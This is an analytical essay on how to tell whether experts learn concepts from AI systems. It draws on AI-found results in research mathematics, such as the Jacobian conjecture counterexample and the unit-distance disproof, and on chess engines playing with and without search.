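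Steady results without the AI don't prove that an expert has learned a new concept either. Go professionals in the Korean army, for example, held steady with little access to engines. But experts may do so because they neither learned anything from the AI nor lost any skill by using it, or because they have memorized its answers. New cases and foils would still be needed to tell memory from understanding.

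Removing the AI also doesn't show how well people judged its advice. The assistants in the fraction, puzzle and Othello experiments had the correct answers, so nobody needed to learn when to distrust them. These studies measured how much people depended on an AI, but not whether they had learned to rely on it appropriately.

Switching to a different AI would test this more directly. Suppose the invented doctor gets a new program that is also right in 80 of 100 cases, but whose mistakes are unrelated to blur. The doctor overruled the old program on 18 of every 100 images and was right on 14 of them. If the doctor keeps overruling the new program on the same kinds of images, only about one in five of those decisions will be correct, and joint accuracy will fall from 90% to about 69%. A doctor who had learned to recognize cancer could still spot many of the new program's mistakes.

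## How can transfer be recognised in research mathematics?

Testing people on new cases and foils can distinguish understanding from memory, but research mathematics has few of either. A chess researcher can choose 25 new positions where one of AlphaZero's ideas works. Nobody can set a similar test in research mathematics, because nobody knows in advance which open problems an AI's proof technique will solve or which are equally hard. If a mathematician tries one and fails, they may have misunderstood the technique, or the problem may be too hard for anyone.

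Mathematics also has no engine to grade each step. A *proof checker*, such as Lean or Isabelle, is a program that checks whether each line of a formal proof follows from earlier lines. It accepts pointless steps as readily as brilliant ones, and it can't measure how close a mathematician with half an idea is to a proof.

Control groups are hard to find too, because a famous result reaches most experts within days. Many mathematicians also use AI for follow-up work, so a good follow-up paper may reflect the AI's ability more than what the person has learned.

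### A ladder of evidence

Mathematicians' work with an AI's result still provides evidence of understanding, some of it much stronger than the rest. The table lists this evidence from weakest to strongest.

| What the mathematician does | Route it fits best | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the result because a proof checker certified it | Learned reliance | They may understand it too, but accepting it doesn't show this |
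| Follows each step of the proof | Memorization of one proof | They may have understood more than anyone has tested |
| Restates or shortens the argument | Some concept acquisition | They reworded it, or an AI shortened it |
| Says where the method must fail, and why | Concept acquisition, including the concept's limits | The limits were already known |
| Uses the idea on a different problem | Concept acquisition, with transfer | They applied a theorem without understanding it, or an AI found the application |

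A mathematician who accepts a result because a proof checker has certified it is using the checker as an oracle, more than the AI that found the proof. This is sensible, but they learn only that the result is true. Someone who follows each step of the proof learns more, but may still not understand why anyone would choose those steps, much as Hills's student can know a reason without being able to use it.

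The order isn't strict. Citing a theorem in a paper on a new problem is weaker evidence than restating it well, because a mathematician can cite a theorem without knowing how anyone proved it. Reusing the method of the proof is much stronger evidence.

### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant describes how the map stretches space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map can be undone near every point. The Jacobian conjecture, posed in 1939, was that another polynomial map can then undo it everywhere.

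On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three variables, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone can check this by arithmetic. For example, the last coordinate of the output is 2x − 3x²y − x³z, which is 0 at the first point and 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0 at the second. The remaining step is to check that the Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) presents an Isabelle verification dated 20 July.

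Someone who makes these checks knows that the conjecture is false, but hasn't learned how to find another counterexample. The formula looks like an extraordinary coincidence. The mathematician Terence Tao calculates in his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026) that 1,299 coefficients of the determinant might have had to cancel, while a general polynomial of this degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

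Tao then explains the map through the factors of a cubic. The polynomial (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) splits into a linear factor and a quadratic factor in three ways, depending on which root goes to the linear factor. Multiplying the two factors therefore sends three different pairs to the same cubic. But if you start from the pair t − 1 and (t − 2)(t − 3) and change the cubic slightly, you can still tell which root belongs to the linear factor, because it is the one near 1. So multiplication can be undone near each pair but not overall, as a counterexample requires. This would fail if the two factors shared a root, so Tao sets their *resultant*, a number that is zero whenever they share one, equal to 1.

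The pairs must still form a space equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, so Tao imposes one more linear condition on the cubics. Such conditions come in three types, depending on whether a related polynomial has three different roots, exactly two equal roots or three equal roots. Only the second type works. Tao verifies this by calculation but says he has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation.

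Tao's post is good evidence of understanding. He rebuilt Alpöge's formula from a simple idea, and he says exactly which part still looks like a miracle to him. He had help, though, because others had already explained the example geometrically. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (van Dobben de Bruyn, 2026) reports that Andy Jiang gave the first such explanation a day after the announcement, and that Jiang had also used AI.

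Van Dobben de Bruyn went further and proved a general theorem, in two or more dimensions, about when spaces of this kind are equivalent to ordinary space. Applied to the counterexample, the theorem shows that the construction works for the type with exactly two equal roots and fails for every other type. It therefore explains the step that Tao could only calculate.

Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, wanted to know how a person could have found the map. No component of an invertible polynomial map can be a product of simpler polynomials, but one component of Alpöge's map is x(2 − 3xy − x²z). In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), van den Essen therefore starts from a similar component, x + x²y + x³z, makes the simplest choice at each step, and arrives at essentially the same map. He also explains that the shorter polynomial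 x + x²y can't produce a counterexample in two dimensions because it has degree 3, and a theorem from 1955 rules out components of prime degree.

He can give a reason for every step, which someone who had only memorized the map could not do. But he took his starting point from Alpöge's map and knew that a solution existed. Some of his choices may seem simple only because they lead to that solution, so the derivation is weaker evidence that he could find a different counterexample.

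Other mathematicians found different counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture. The easiest way to make one is to add a fourth variable that the map leaves unchanged, which gives a counterexample in four dimensions but requires no understanding of how the map acts on the first three variables. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) instead generalizes another geometric explanation, in which the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a curve, and proves that several of the new maps are not lower-dimensional ones with extra coordinates.

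*An Explicit Characteristic-2 Counterexample to the Separable Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) applies the idea of factoring a cubic to a related conjecture about number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0. Alpöge's formula fails there because its determinant of −2 becomes zero, so copying the formula would not have been enough. The two problems are closely related, but this kind of extension requires the idea behind the formula. The original conjecture is still open in two dimensions, as *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026) notes, and nobody has yet made the idea work there.

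### Points at distance one

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. His best arrangement was a square grid. On a grid with whole-number coordinates, every point far enough from the edge has 12 others at distance 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Erdős chose a distance that arises in as many ways as possible and shrank the grid until that distance was 1. This gives n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant *c*, and he conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better.

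OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. The model's construction produces at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for some fixed δ > 0. Each point of Erdős's grid corresponds to a number a + bi, where *i* is the square root of −1, and he used more and more prime numbers to produce equal distances. The model instead kept the primes fixed and used numbers from larger and larger number systems. These numbers form grids in many dimensions, which the model projected onto the plane.

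This is also a counterexample, but checking it requires following a proof rather than substituting a few numbers. The proof contains a method that people can reuse.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues, shortens and generalizes the model's proof. The original proof controlled the behavior of several primes at once. Will Sawin, one of the nine, saw that a single prime was enough, which made part of the argument unnecessary. The new version gives a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸.

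Sawin then raised δ to 0.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). The best known upper limit is 1/3. One of his changes was to slightly weaken what the earlier proofs required of the primes, which made suitable number systems much easier to construct. To do this, he had to know which conditions the method needs. His improvement is strong evidence that he understood the method, though a better result on the same problem isn't far transfer.

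Sawin also explains why the method has difficulty with a related problem, which asks for arrangements with as few different distances as possible. Each useful prime *p* improves the result by a factor of only about 1 + 1/p in each dimension. All 25 primes below 100 would together contribute a factor of about 5, and the loss from making so many primes meet the required conditions grows much faster than the gain. He finds a similar obstacle in the three-dimensional version of Erdős's problem. These rough calculations don't prove that the method must fail, but they show that he can predict where it stops working.

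#### How much did the experts already know?

Sawin's success may reflect his earlier knowledge more than what he learned from the AI. Most of the tools were already in the literature. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, believes the same group would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them a month earlier and asked them to look for one. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build one from number systems of limited size. He had thought of letting the size grow, but found the prospect "very scary".

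Sawin gives a good reason why people didn't pursue the idea of using a growing sequence of number systems. Every fixed system gives exactly the bound that Erdős already had, so nothing suggested that a growing sequence would do better. The experts had the tools but no sign that the tools applied, like the students in Gick and Holyoak's experiment who remembered the general's plan but didn't think of using it to solve the tumor problem.

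Timothy Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. For this one, he proposes three:

- look for a counterexample
- generalize the best known construction
- try a sequence of growing number systems while keeping the primes bounded

He doubts that these are quite enough, but thinks the full list would be fairly short. In a simple version of his measure, the difficulty is 2ᵏ + t, where *k* is the length of the hints in bits and *t* is the time the expert then needs. An extra bit doubles the first term because an expert without that bit would have to try twice as many possibilities.

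Thomas Bloom asks whether the proof has taught mathematicians anything new about discrete geometry and answers "a moderated yes". They have learned that number theory is more useful there than they suspected, but the proof provides no new geometric tools. So the concept they gained may be a better sense of when to use methods they already had.

### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

Quantum computers can answer some yes-or-no questions after reading exponentially less of the input than an ordinary computer must. The known examples depend on inputs with a special structure, such as a repeating pattern. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made a conjecture about polynomials that, if true, would imply that such structure is necessary.

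Take a polynomial *p* of degree *d* whose inputs are bits and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The *influence* of bit *i* is the average squared change in *p* when that bit flips:

Inf_i(p) = E[(p(x) − p(xⁱ))²]

Here xⁱ is the input *x* with bit *i* flipped. The conjecture is that if *p* has low degree and varies noticeably, at least one bit has a noticeable influence. If the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer can imitate the quantum one on most inputs by repeatedly reading the most influential remaining bit.

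In 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Aaronson (2019), in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, wrote that it looked "very approachable and clear", although he had not yet studied it carefully. The proof was later withdrawn. So a proof can seem clear to an expert while it contains a mistake that nobody has found yet.

That risk is much smaller for *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026), because Lean has checked its main theorem. AI models produced the mathematics in a system that David Turturean built at Physical Superintelligence. The theorem states that some bit has influence of at least a constant times Var(*p*)^(5/2)/*d*⁶, where Var(*p*) is the variance of *p*. Anyone can rely on this result without reading the 60-page paper.

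#### Certificates that share the work

The central idea concerns *certificates*, which are sets of input bits that settle the answer. For example, if the answer is the majority of three bits and the input is 1, 1, 1, any two of the bits form a certificate. A *fractional certificate* instead gives each bit a weight, so that the bits in any set of flips that changes the answer have a total weight of at least 1. In the example, a weight of 1/2 on each bit works because at least two bits must flip to change the majority. The size of a fractional certificate is the sum of its weights, which here is 1.5.

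Every certificate for "yes" must share a bit with every certificate for "no", since otherwise some input would satisfy both. If the certificates are small, a few bits are likely to appear in many of them, and we would expect those bits to be influential. Fractional certificates can overlap very little, so this reasoning is not enough for them. The new inequality closes the gap:

largest influence ≥ 4 × E[1/cost, counting only "yes" inputs] × E[1/cost, counting only "no" inputs]

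If the answer is the first bit, every certificate has size 1 and half the inputs are "yes", so the right-hand side is 4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1. The first bit does have an influence of 1, since flipping it always changes the answer. Other researchers had already shown that low-degree polynomials have small fractional certificates, so the inequality provided the remaining step from those certificates to influential bits.

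#### What the experts did with it

Four days after Turturean posted the proof, Blanc, Docter and colleagues reorganized it into four main steps in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (2026). They accepted a weaker bound to simplify the argument, and related each step to earlier work.

They also explain why the inequality needs small certificates for both "yes" and "no". Suppose a million voters are split into groups of about 16, and a proposal passes if everyone in at least one group supports it. About 16 votes can certify that it passed, but a single voter changes the outcome only about 12 times in a million. So small certificates for "yes" alone don't guarantee an influential voter. The example also refutes a conjecture that Lovett and Zhang had hoped to use to prove the result.

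Being able to say which assumption a theorem needs is a good sign of understanding. However, Turturean's paper, which an AI model drafted and he edited, also discusses Lovett and Zhang's approach, so part of this comparison may have come from there. Blanc and colleagues also acknowledge a gap in their understanding. The hardest step adds and subtracts contributions from all possible rearrangements of a set, so that many unwanted contributions cancel. They call this step "magical" and have an elementary proof only for a special case.

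*A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder, 2026) comes close to a before-and-after test of learning. The three had spent four months trying to prove the conjecture with their own framework, but lacked anything like Turturean's inequality. Four days after his proof appeared, they had a short proof that uses a special case of the inequality inside their framework. They also prove this special case themselves rather than taking it on trust.

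The speed of this success is strong evidence that the AI had found something they lacked, and good evidence that they could fit the inequality into an argument it was not made for. But they were proving the same conjecture and had already built most of the argument. Using the inequality to settle an unrelated question would be better evidence of far transfer, but the proof appeared less than a month ago, so there has been little time for that.

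### Separating the person's work from the AI's

Mathematicians can credit follow-up work to the right source only if they know how its authors used AI. Many authors now disclose this:

| Follow-up | Disclosed use of AI |
|---|---|
| Tao | Discussed the problem with a chatbot and had it confirm several calculations |
| Van Dobben de Bruyn | None |
| Gao | The main idea and framework are his; Claude Fable 5 assisted with proofs and writing, and Codex with checking, revision and showing which maps are new |
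| Alon and colleagues | ChatGPT helped find a convenient reference |
| Blanc and colleagues | Used Anthropic's public models while working to understand the proof and explain it |
| Huffstutler and colleagues | Used ChatGPT 5.6 and 6 during the four months before Turturean's result |

Van Dobben de Bruyn's theorem is the clearest case of a person building on an AI's discovery, because he used no AI himself. Gao's case is harder to judge. He proved that his maps are different, which makes them better evidence of transfer than a map with an added coordinate, but Codex helped with that part of the work. Huffstutler and colleagues describe the months before Turturean's proof, but they do not say whether they used AI in the four days after it, when they finished their own proof.

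When a paper discloses that an AI "assisted", the AI may have corrected algebra or supplied the crucial step. A more useful disclosure would state who first proposed each main lemma and include dated notes or saved conversations. This would describe how the authors produced the paper, but it wouldn't show what they understand now. They may have since mastered a proof they got from an AI, or they may have written every line themselves by following a familiar method.

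An unaided explanation would test this more directly. The mathematician would present the argument at a blackboard, and a colleague would change one of its conditions and ask what happens. In the unit-distance construction, for example, the colleague could ask what goes wrong if the primes grow with the number system. The correct answer is that the extra exponent shrinks towards zero. The questions have to go beyond the published papers, because a well-prepared speaker could recite answers that appear there.

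Such questions already arise in ordinary research. Ashley Montanaro asked Huffstutler and colleagues whether their argument also proved the stronger version of the conjecture, which concerns polynomials. They found that it did and added the proof as an appendix. If they had worked this out without AI, it would be good evidence that they understood how generally their argument applied.

Gowers's hints could provide a more controlled test. AI companies sometimes have new results that they haven't published, and OpenAI showed its unit-distance proof to outside mathematicians before announcing it. A company that had solved two related problems could let some experts study the first solution while equally qualified experts study an unrelated proof. Both groups would then work on the second problem without AI, receiving one hint at a time. If the experts who had studied the first solution needed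 fewer hints, they would have learned something from it that they could use on another problem.

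## What does each route show about the AI's superiority?

The mathematicians who reused the unit-distance method showed that people can understand it, but the model may have found it only by trying more combinations than a person could. An AI may outperform experts because it calculates faster or because it has learned something they haven't. Of the three routes, concept acquisition provides the most evidence about which explanation is correct.

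### Speed, numbers and quality

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways in which an intellect could far surpass ours. The reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarizes them:

- A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster.
- A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects working together.
- A *quality superintelligence* does intellectual work that people can't do in practice, although it need not be faster or better at the things they can do.

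An *FAQ* on superintelligence explains quality with the example of a dog's brain, which would not become equivalent to a human brain no matter how much it was sped up.

Bostrom meant his terms for systems with very broad abilities. Leo and Pablo's *Collective superintelligence*, for instance, includes the condition that the system vastly outperforms all existing ones across many general domains. AlphaZero plays only a few board games, so it is not a superintelligence of any kind, but its advantage over people could still be in speed or quality.

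Schut and colleagues list three sources of an AI's advantage. In these terms, computing power corresponds to speed, while new ways of reasoning and knowledge that people lack are closer to quality. The researchers call both of the latter "superhuman knowledge", and their experiment can't separate them. For example, the bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice could count as either, because AlphaZero used the old idea of provoking a weakness in a surprising way.

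One kind of superiority can also produce another. Bostrom says that the three kinds differ in *direct reach*, meaning the tasks they are good at now, but have the same *indirect reach*, because each could eventually create the others. AlphaZero is a small example. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports that it trained on 44 million games. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. AlphaZero's training speed may therefore have given it knowledge it can use in a game without much further calculation.

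### What follows from each route

If a player memorizes an engine's replies and gets better results, the replies were probably better than the player's own in those positions. But a program with no general ideas about chess could have found those replies by searching long enough. The same is true of the new joseki that Go professionals may have memorized since 2017, which help whether or not the engine used a concept to find them.

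Justified reliance shows that the AI is more reliable than the expert in the cases where the expert defers to it. A program that reads skin images might be more reliable because it never gets tired, was trained on more images, or uses a cue that doctors don't know about. A doctor who defers to it would get the same results whichever reason is true.

They don't even show that the AI is better overall. Suppose a doctor is right on 70 of 100 images and a program on 60. On 20 of these images, all of one rare type, the doctor is right 10 times and the program 18 times. If the doctor defers to the program on that type alone, the doctor's total rises to 78.

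Concept acquisition shows more about the AI's superiority than imitation does. If an expert learns an idea from the AI's moves and uses it unaided in new cases, the moves contained something useful that the expert lacked and that a human can learn.

Even when people learn an idea from an AI's moves, the AI may not represent that idea as a concept. People might notice a pattern in moves that a program found one at a time by search. Schut and colleagues have better evidence than the moves alone, because they extracted their concepts from activity inside AlphaZero's network. Even in that study, the concepts people learned account for only part of the AI's lead. After studying, the grandmasters still missed AlphaZero's move in about half of the positions.

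Invented probabilities can show how much each result should change our minds. Suppose it is equally likely that an engine's advantage in some type of position comes from a concept or from search alone. Memorized answers would help experts just as much in either case, so an improvement from memorization leaves the probability of a concept at 50%. Now suppose that an experiment on concept learning would succeed 60% of the time if there is a concept, and 10% of the time if there is only search, because of luck or priming. The probability of a concept is then

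after a success: 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 86%

after a failure: 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 31%

A success changes the probability more than a failure does, because teaching can fail for many reasons even when there is a concept to teach. But if people can often find a pattern in moves that come from search alone, the 10% figure is too low and a success should change the probability less.

### When nobody manages to teach the concept

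When an expert learns a concept from an AI, that is evidence that people lacked the concept, but not that they were unable to understand it. If AlphaZero had a concept that no human could understand, no experiment could teach it. Successful teaching therefore can't show that an AI is superior to people in the way that people are superior to dogs, and unsuccessful teaching is hard to interpret.

In the summary of the 2023 version of their grandmaster study, Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". At most, this is true of the concepts the grandmasters learned, and the researchers had already filtered out concepts that seemed hard to teach.

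The filter also tested whether a network could learn a concept, which doesn't establish whether a person could. The student network had the same structure as AlphaZero, so it could presumably represent anything the finished program could. People may be unable to learn some of the concepts that passed and may easily learn some that failed.

When experts fail to learn a supposed concept, there are at least four possible explanations, and researchers can test three of them directly:

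- There may be no concept, only a set of moves that the engine found by search. If a weaker network trained on some of the positions does no better on the others, this becomes more likely.
- The teaching may be poor. Researchers could add more examples, include foils, or let the experts try their own moves against the engine.
- The idea may require too much calculation, as in the attack on KataGo that Pelrine seemed to understand but couldn't carry out. A computer that did only the calculations would show whether they were the obstacle.
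- The concept may be beyond human grasp. Researchers can reach this conclusion only by ruling out the other explanations, and they can never try every way of teaching.

### Can people understand anything that an AI can?

The physicist David Deutsch argues that humans can understand anything explicable, which would rule out the last explanation. The forum post *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* quotes his reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch says that if we lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If no amount of computing would help, he thinks Rees's suggestion amounts to claiming that the world is not explicable, which he compares to believing in the supernatural.

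In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch argues that computing can make up for any gap in what a brain can do. A brain can run any program that a computer can, given enough time and memory. If some insight required a special part of the brain, that part would itself be a kind of computer, and an artificial device could do its job. Deutsch accepts that there are practical limits. For example, finding the shortest route through some sets of cities would take us longer than the age of the universe.

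Limits on the brain's speed and memory matter a great deal to an expert, and Patel doubts that people can easily expand either. One commenter on the forum post adds that only a machine with infinite memory is truly universal, so a finite memory restricts which theories a person can consider. Another replies that people can create more memory whenever they need it.

A different objection is that people can carry out a calculation without understanding the result. A grandmaster checking one position a minute on paper would need about 1,200 years to work through the 640 million positions of a deep Stockfish search, and would then know the best move but not necessarily why it was best. One commenter similarly argues that a small child could learn to manipulate the symbols of logic but would have no idea what the manipulations were for.

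Deutsch could reply that his claim is about explanations, and that following instructions is not the same as having an explanation. This is a good reply for moves that work only because millions of separate variations happen to turn out well. There may be no shorter explanation of such a move for anyone to grasp, in which case the engine's advantage is speed. The reply is less convincing when an explanation is compact enough for an AI to use but too large for a person to keep in mind. Deutsch would say that the person needs more memory, but a grandmaster can't add memory during a tournament.

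*The end of science* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2019) distinguishes the limits of bare brains from those of "scaffolded" brains, which have the help of tools. Deutsch's argument is about scaffolded brains, but an unaided test examines something close to a bare one. An expert who fails such a test is therefore not a counterexample to Deutsch's argument, and the argument gives no reason to expect the expert to pass.

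Scaffolding also makes it harder to tell whether players understand a concept or are relying on the aid. A notebook helps them keep track of their own reasoning, but an engine gives them conclusions they didn't reach themselves.

They also distinguish between representational and imaginative limits. Someone may be able to state and use a correct theory without finding it intuitive. In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) use a related distinction to argue against the philosopher Colin McGinn, who thinks that questions such as how the mind relates to the body have scientific answers that we can't reach. Similarly, a grandmaster could use a chess concept correctly even if it feels "not natural".

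In *The end of science*, Boudry and his colleagues also argue that anyone who declares a mystery permanent should show that no possible combination of tools would bring us closer to solving it. Nobody could realistically show that about one of AlphaZero's concepts, and nobody can show that people will eventually understand all of them, so a failed attempt to teach one should leave open whether people could ever understand it.

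### Chess without search

Researchers can separate knowledge from computing power by taking away the engine's search. If it still plays well, it must have stored something useful during training. Ruoss and colleagues did this with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. They had the chess engine Stockfish rate every legal move in positions from 10 million online games, with 50 milliseconds for each move. They then trained the network to predict those ratings. During a game, the network rates each legal move once and plays the one with the highest rating, without exploring any replies.

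The network achieved a rating of 2895 against people on the chess site Lichess in blitz games, where each player has only a few minutes. Memorizing whole positions can't explain this, since almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. The network also solved 95.4% of its test puzzles, though only 1.33% of them started from a position it had trained on. It may have relied on smaller patterns, as human masters seem to.

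However, the same network's rating was only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people may resign lost positions where programs would keep playing, that programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely, and that ratings from the two groups of opponents may not be comparable. The network also had help from Stockfish. When the network rated its top five moves as almost certain wins, the researchers checked this with Stockfish and, if Stockfish's evaluation matched, let Stockfish choose among those moves.

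Their tournament between programs shows how much search adds. Each search in the table examined up to 400 continuations before a move:

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 | 478 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 | 440 |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design. Without search, it was only 52 points behind AlphaZero with search, so its better network made up for almost everything AlphaZero gained from search.

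Networks have improved since then. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that a network trained on Leela's games reached a rating of 2466 without search, compared with 2299 for Ruoss and colleagues' network on the same scale. A version that makes only one pass through the network per move reached 2374.

Search still adds a great deal to an engine's strength. The engine in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) was rated 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches a move, though the last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 points. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, both with search. The two papers' ratings come from different scales, so subtracting a rating in one from a rating in the other would not give the exact value of search. An engine's strength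 also can't be split into fixed shares of knowledge and search, because search works better when the engine evaluates positions well.

#### Knowledge that beats a deeper search

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) gives an example in which stored knowledge did better than an enormous search. In a game against Stockfish, Leela was losing but built a *fortress*, a defensive position that the stronger side can't break. After examining 11 billion positions, Stockfish still rated its advantage at +7, which normally means a certain win. Without searching, one of the paper's networks found the only move that draws and gave a draw a probability of 76%.

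The researchers also describe a position that works like a foil. Black can trap a white rook on b3 by pushing a pawn to b4, but only because White's own pawn on b2 blocks the rook's retreat. The network gave the push a probability of 37%, the highest of any move. When they removed the b2 pawn, this fell to about 5% and a different move ranked first. The network had apparently learned when the idea works as well as how to play it.

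Monroe and Chalmers chose these examples from games played by their own networks, so the examples don't show how often knowledge beats search. They also concern fortresses and trapped rooks, which strong players already know about, and the researchers describe the network's understanding as humanlike. The examples therefore show that knowledge can replace search, but not that the network has learned something people don't know.

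#### Some calculation inside a single pass

A network without search may still look ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied positions where Leela finds a single best line. They trained a simple program to predict the best move two turns ahead from Leela's internal activity, and it did so with 92% accuracy. They also found that activity on the squares of future moves strongly affected Leela's choice. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found signs that a network can look up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines.

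On some puzzles, the winning move is prominent in the network's middle layers, but the final layers favor a safer move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) attributes such errors to learned preferences that override look-ahead.

Even in a single pass, Monroe and colleagues' network performs 7.6 billion arithmetic operations to choose a move, which would take a person about 240 years at one operation a second. So removing search shows that the network has stored useful knowledge, but not that the knowledge is in a form people could learn.

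### Giving people more time

Blitz is a poor test of whether a network's knowledge of chess is better than people's, because people have very little time to calculate. In a longer game they could use the extra time to search, while a network without search would play the same moves. If strong grandmasters then started to beat it, its success in blitz would have come largely from its speed. If they didn't, its knowledge of chess would probably be better than theirs.

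Apparently nobody has run this test. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) say in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that none of these networks has played at classical time controls, which give each player hours. They therefore avoid calling such networks "grandmaster" level, and add that players of equal strength tend to have higher ratings online than in tournaments.

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts had more time than in blitz, and Schut and colleagues expected them to analyze each position in depth. The grandmasters still found only a quarter of AlphaZero's moves before studying, which counts against haste as the main reason they missed the rest. But more time can't make up for the difference in computing power. At one position a second, a person would need an hour to examine the 3,600 positions that AlphaZero examines in 0.06 seconds.

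Another approach is to reduce the engine's search to roughly human levels. A grandmaster considers perhaps hundreds of moves per decision, and AlphaZero's 400 continuations are in the same range. With that much search, AlphaZero was rated 171 points above Ruoss and colleagues' network, which means an expected score of about 73% against it. Since that network did so well against people in blitz, the restricted AlphaZero probably would too. This suggests that AlphaZero's advantage comes partly from knowledge, but the comparison is indirect and covers only fast games.

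Researchers could also help players calculate without showing them the engine's evaluations. A program would check the lines players choose for forced checkmates and lost pieces, but it wouldn't suggest moves or rate quiet positions. Suppose a grandmaster finds the engine's move in 25 of 100 positions with ten minutes for each, 35 with a whole day for each, and 60 with the program's help. Much of the gap between the grandmaster and the engine would then come from calculation. The other 40 positions might depend on a concept, or on calculation that the program didn't cover.

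With a whole day, though, the grandmaster might also discover the concept. A second test with new positions and ten minutes for each would help show whether that had happened. A grandmaster who had only calculated more would score about 25% again, while one who had learned the concept would still score higher.

These tests should include whole games as well as puzzles. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a network on puzzles alone, it improved more on tactical tests than any of their other versions but lost about 260 rating points. People learn differently from networks, but the grandmaster study tested the grandmasters only on puzzles, so it can't show whether their overall play improved.

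### From observations to conclusions

| Observation | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Experts do better by repeating the AI's answers in cases they studied | The answers were better than their own in those cases | Whether the AI found them through search or knowledge |
| Experts do better by deferring to the AI in certain cases | The AI is more reliable in those cases | Why it is more reliable, and whether it is better overall |
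| Experts learn an idea from the AI and use it unaided in new cases | The AI's output contained useful knowledge they lacked, and people can hold it | Whether the AI has the same concept, and how much of its lead the concept explains |
| Experts fail to learn a supposed concept | Very little without further tests | Whether it is beyond human grasp, too costly to calculate, badly taught or not there |
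| Experts catch up when they get more time or help with calculation | Computing power explained much of the gap | Whether they also discovered a concept along the way |
| An engine still plays strongly without search | It stored useful knowledge during training | Whether people lack that knowledge, and whether they could learn it |
| An engine without search beats top players in long games (not yet tested) | Its stored knowledge gives it an advantage that extra human thinking time does not remove | Whether people could learn enough of it to catch up |
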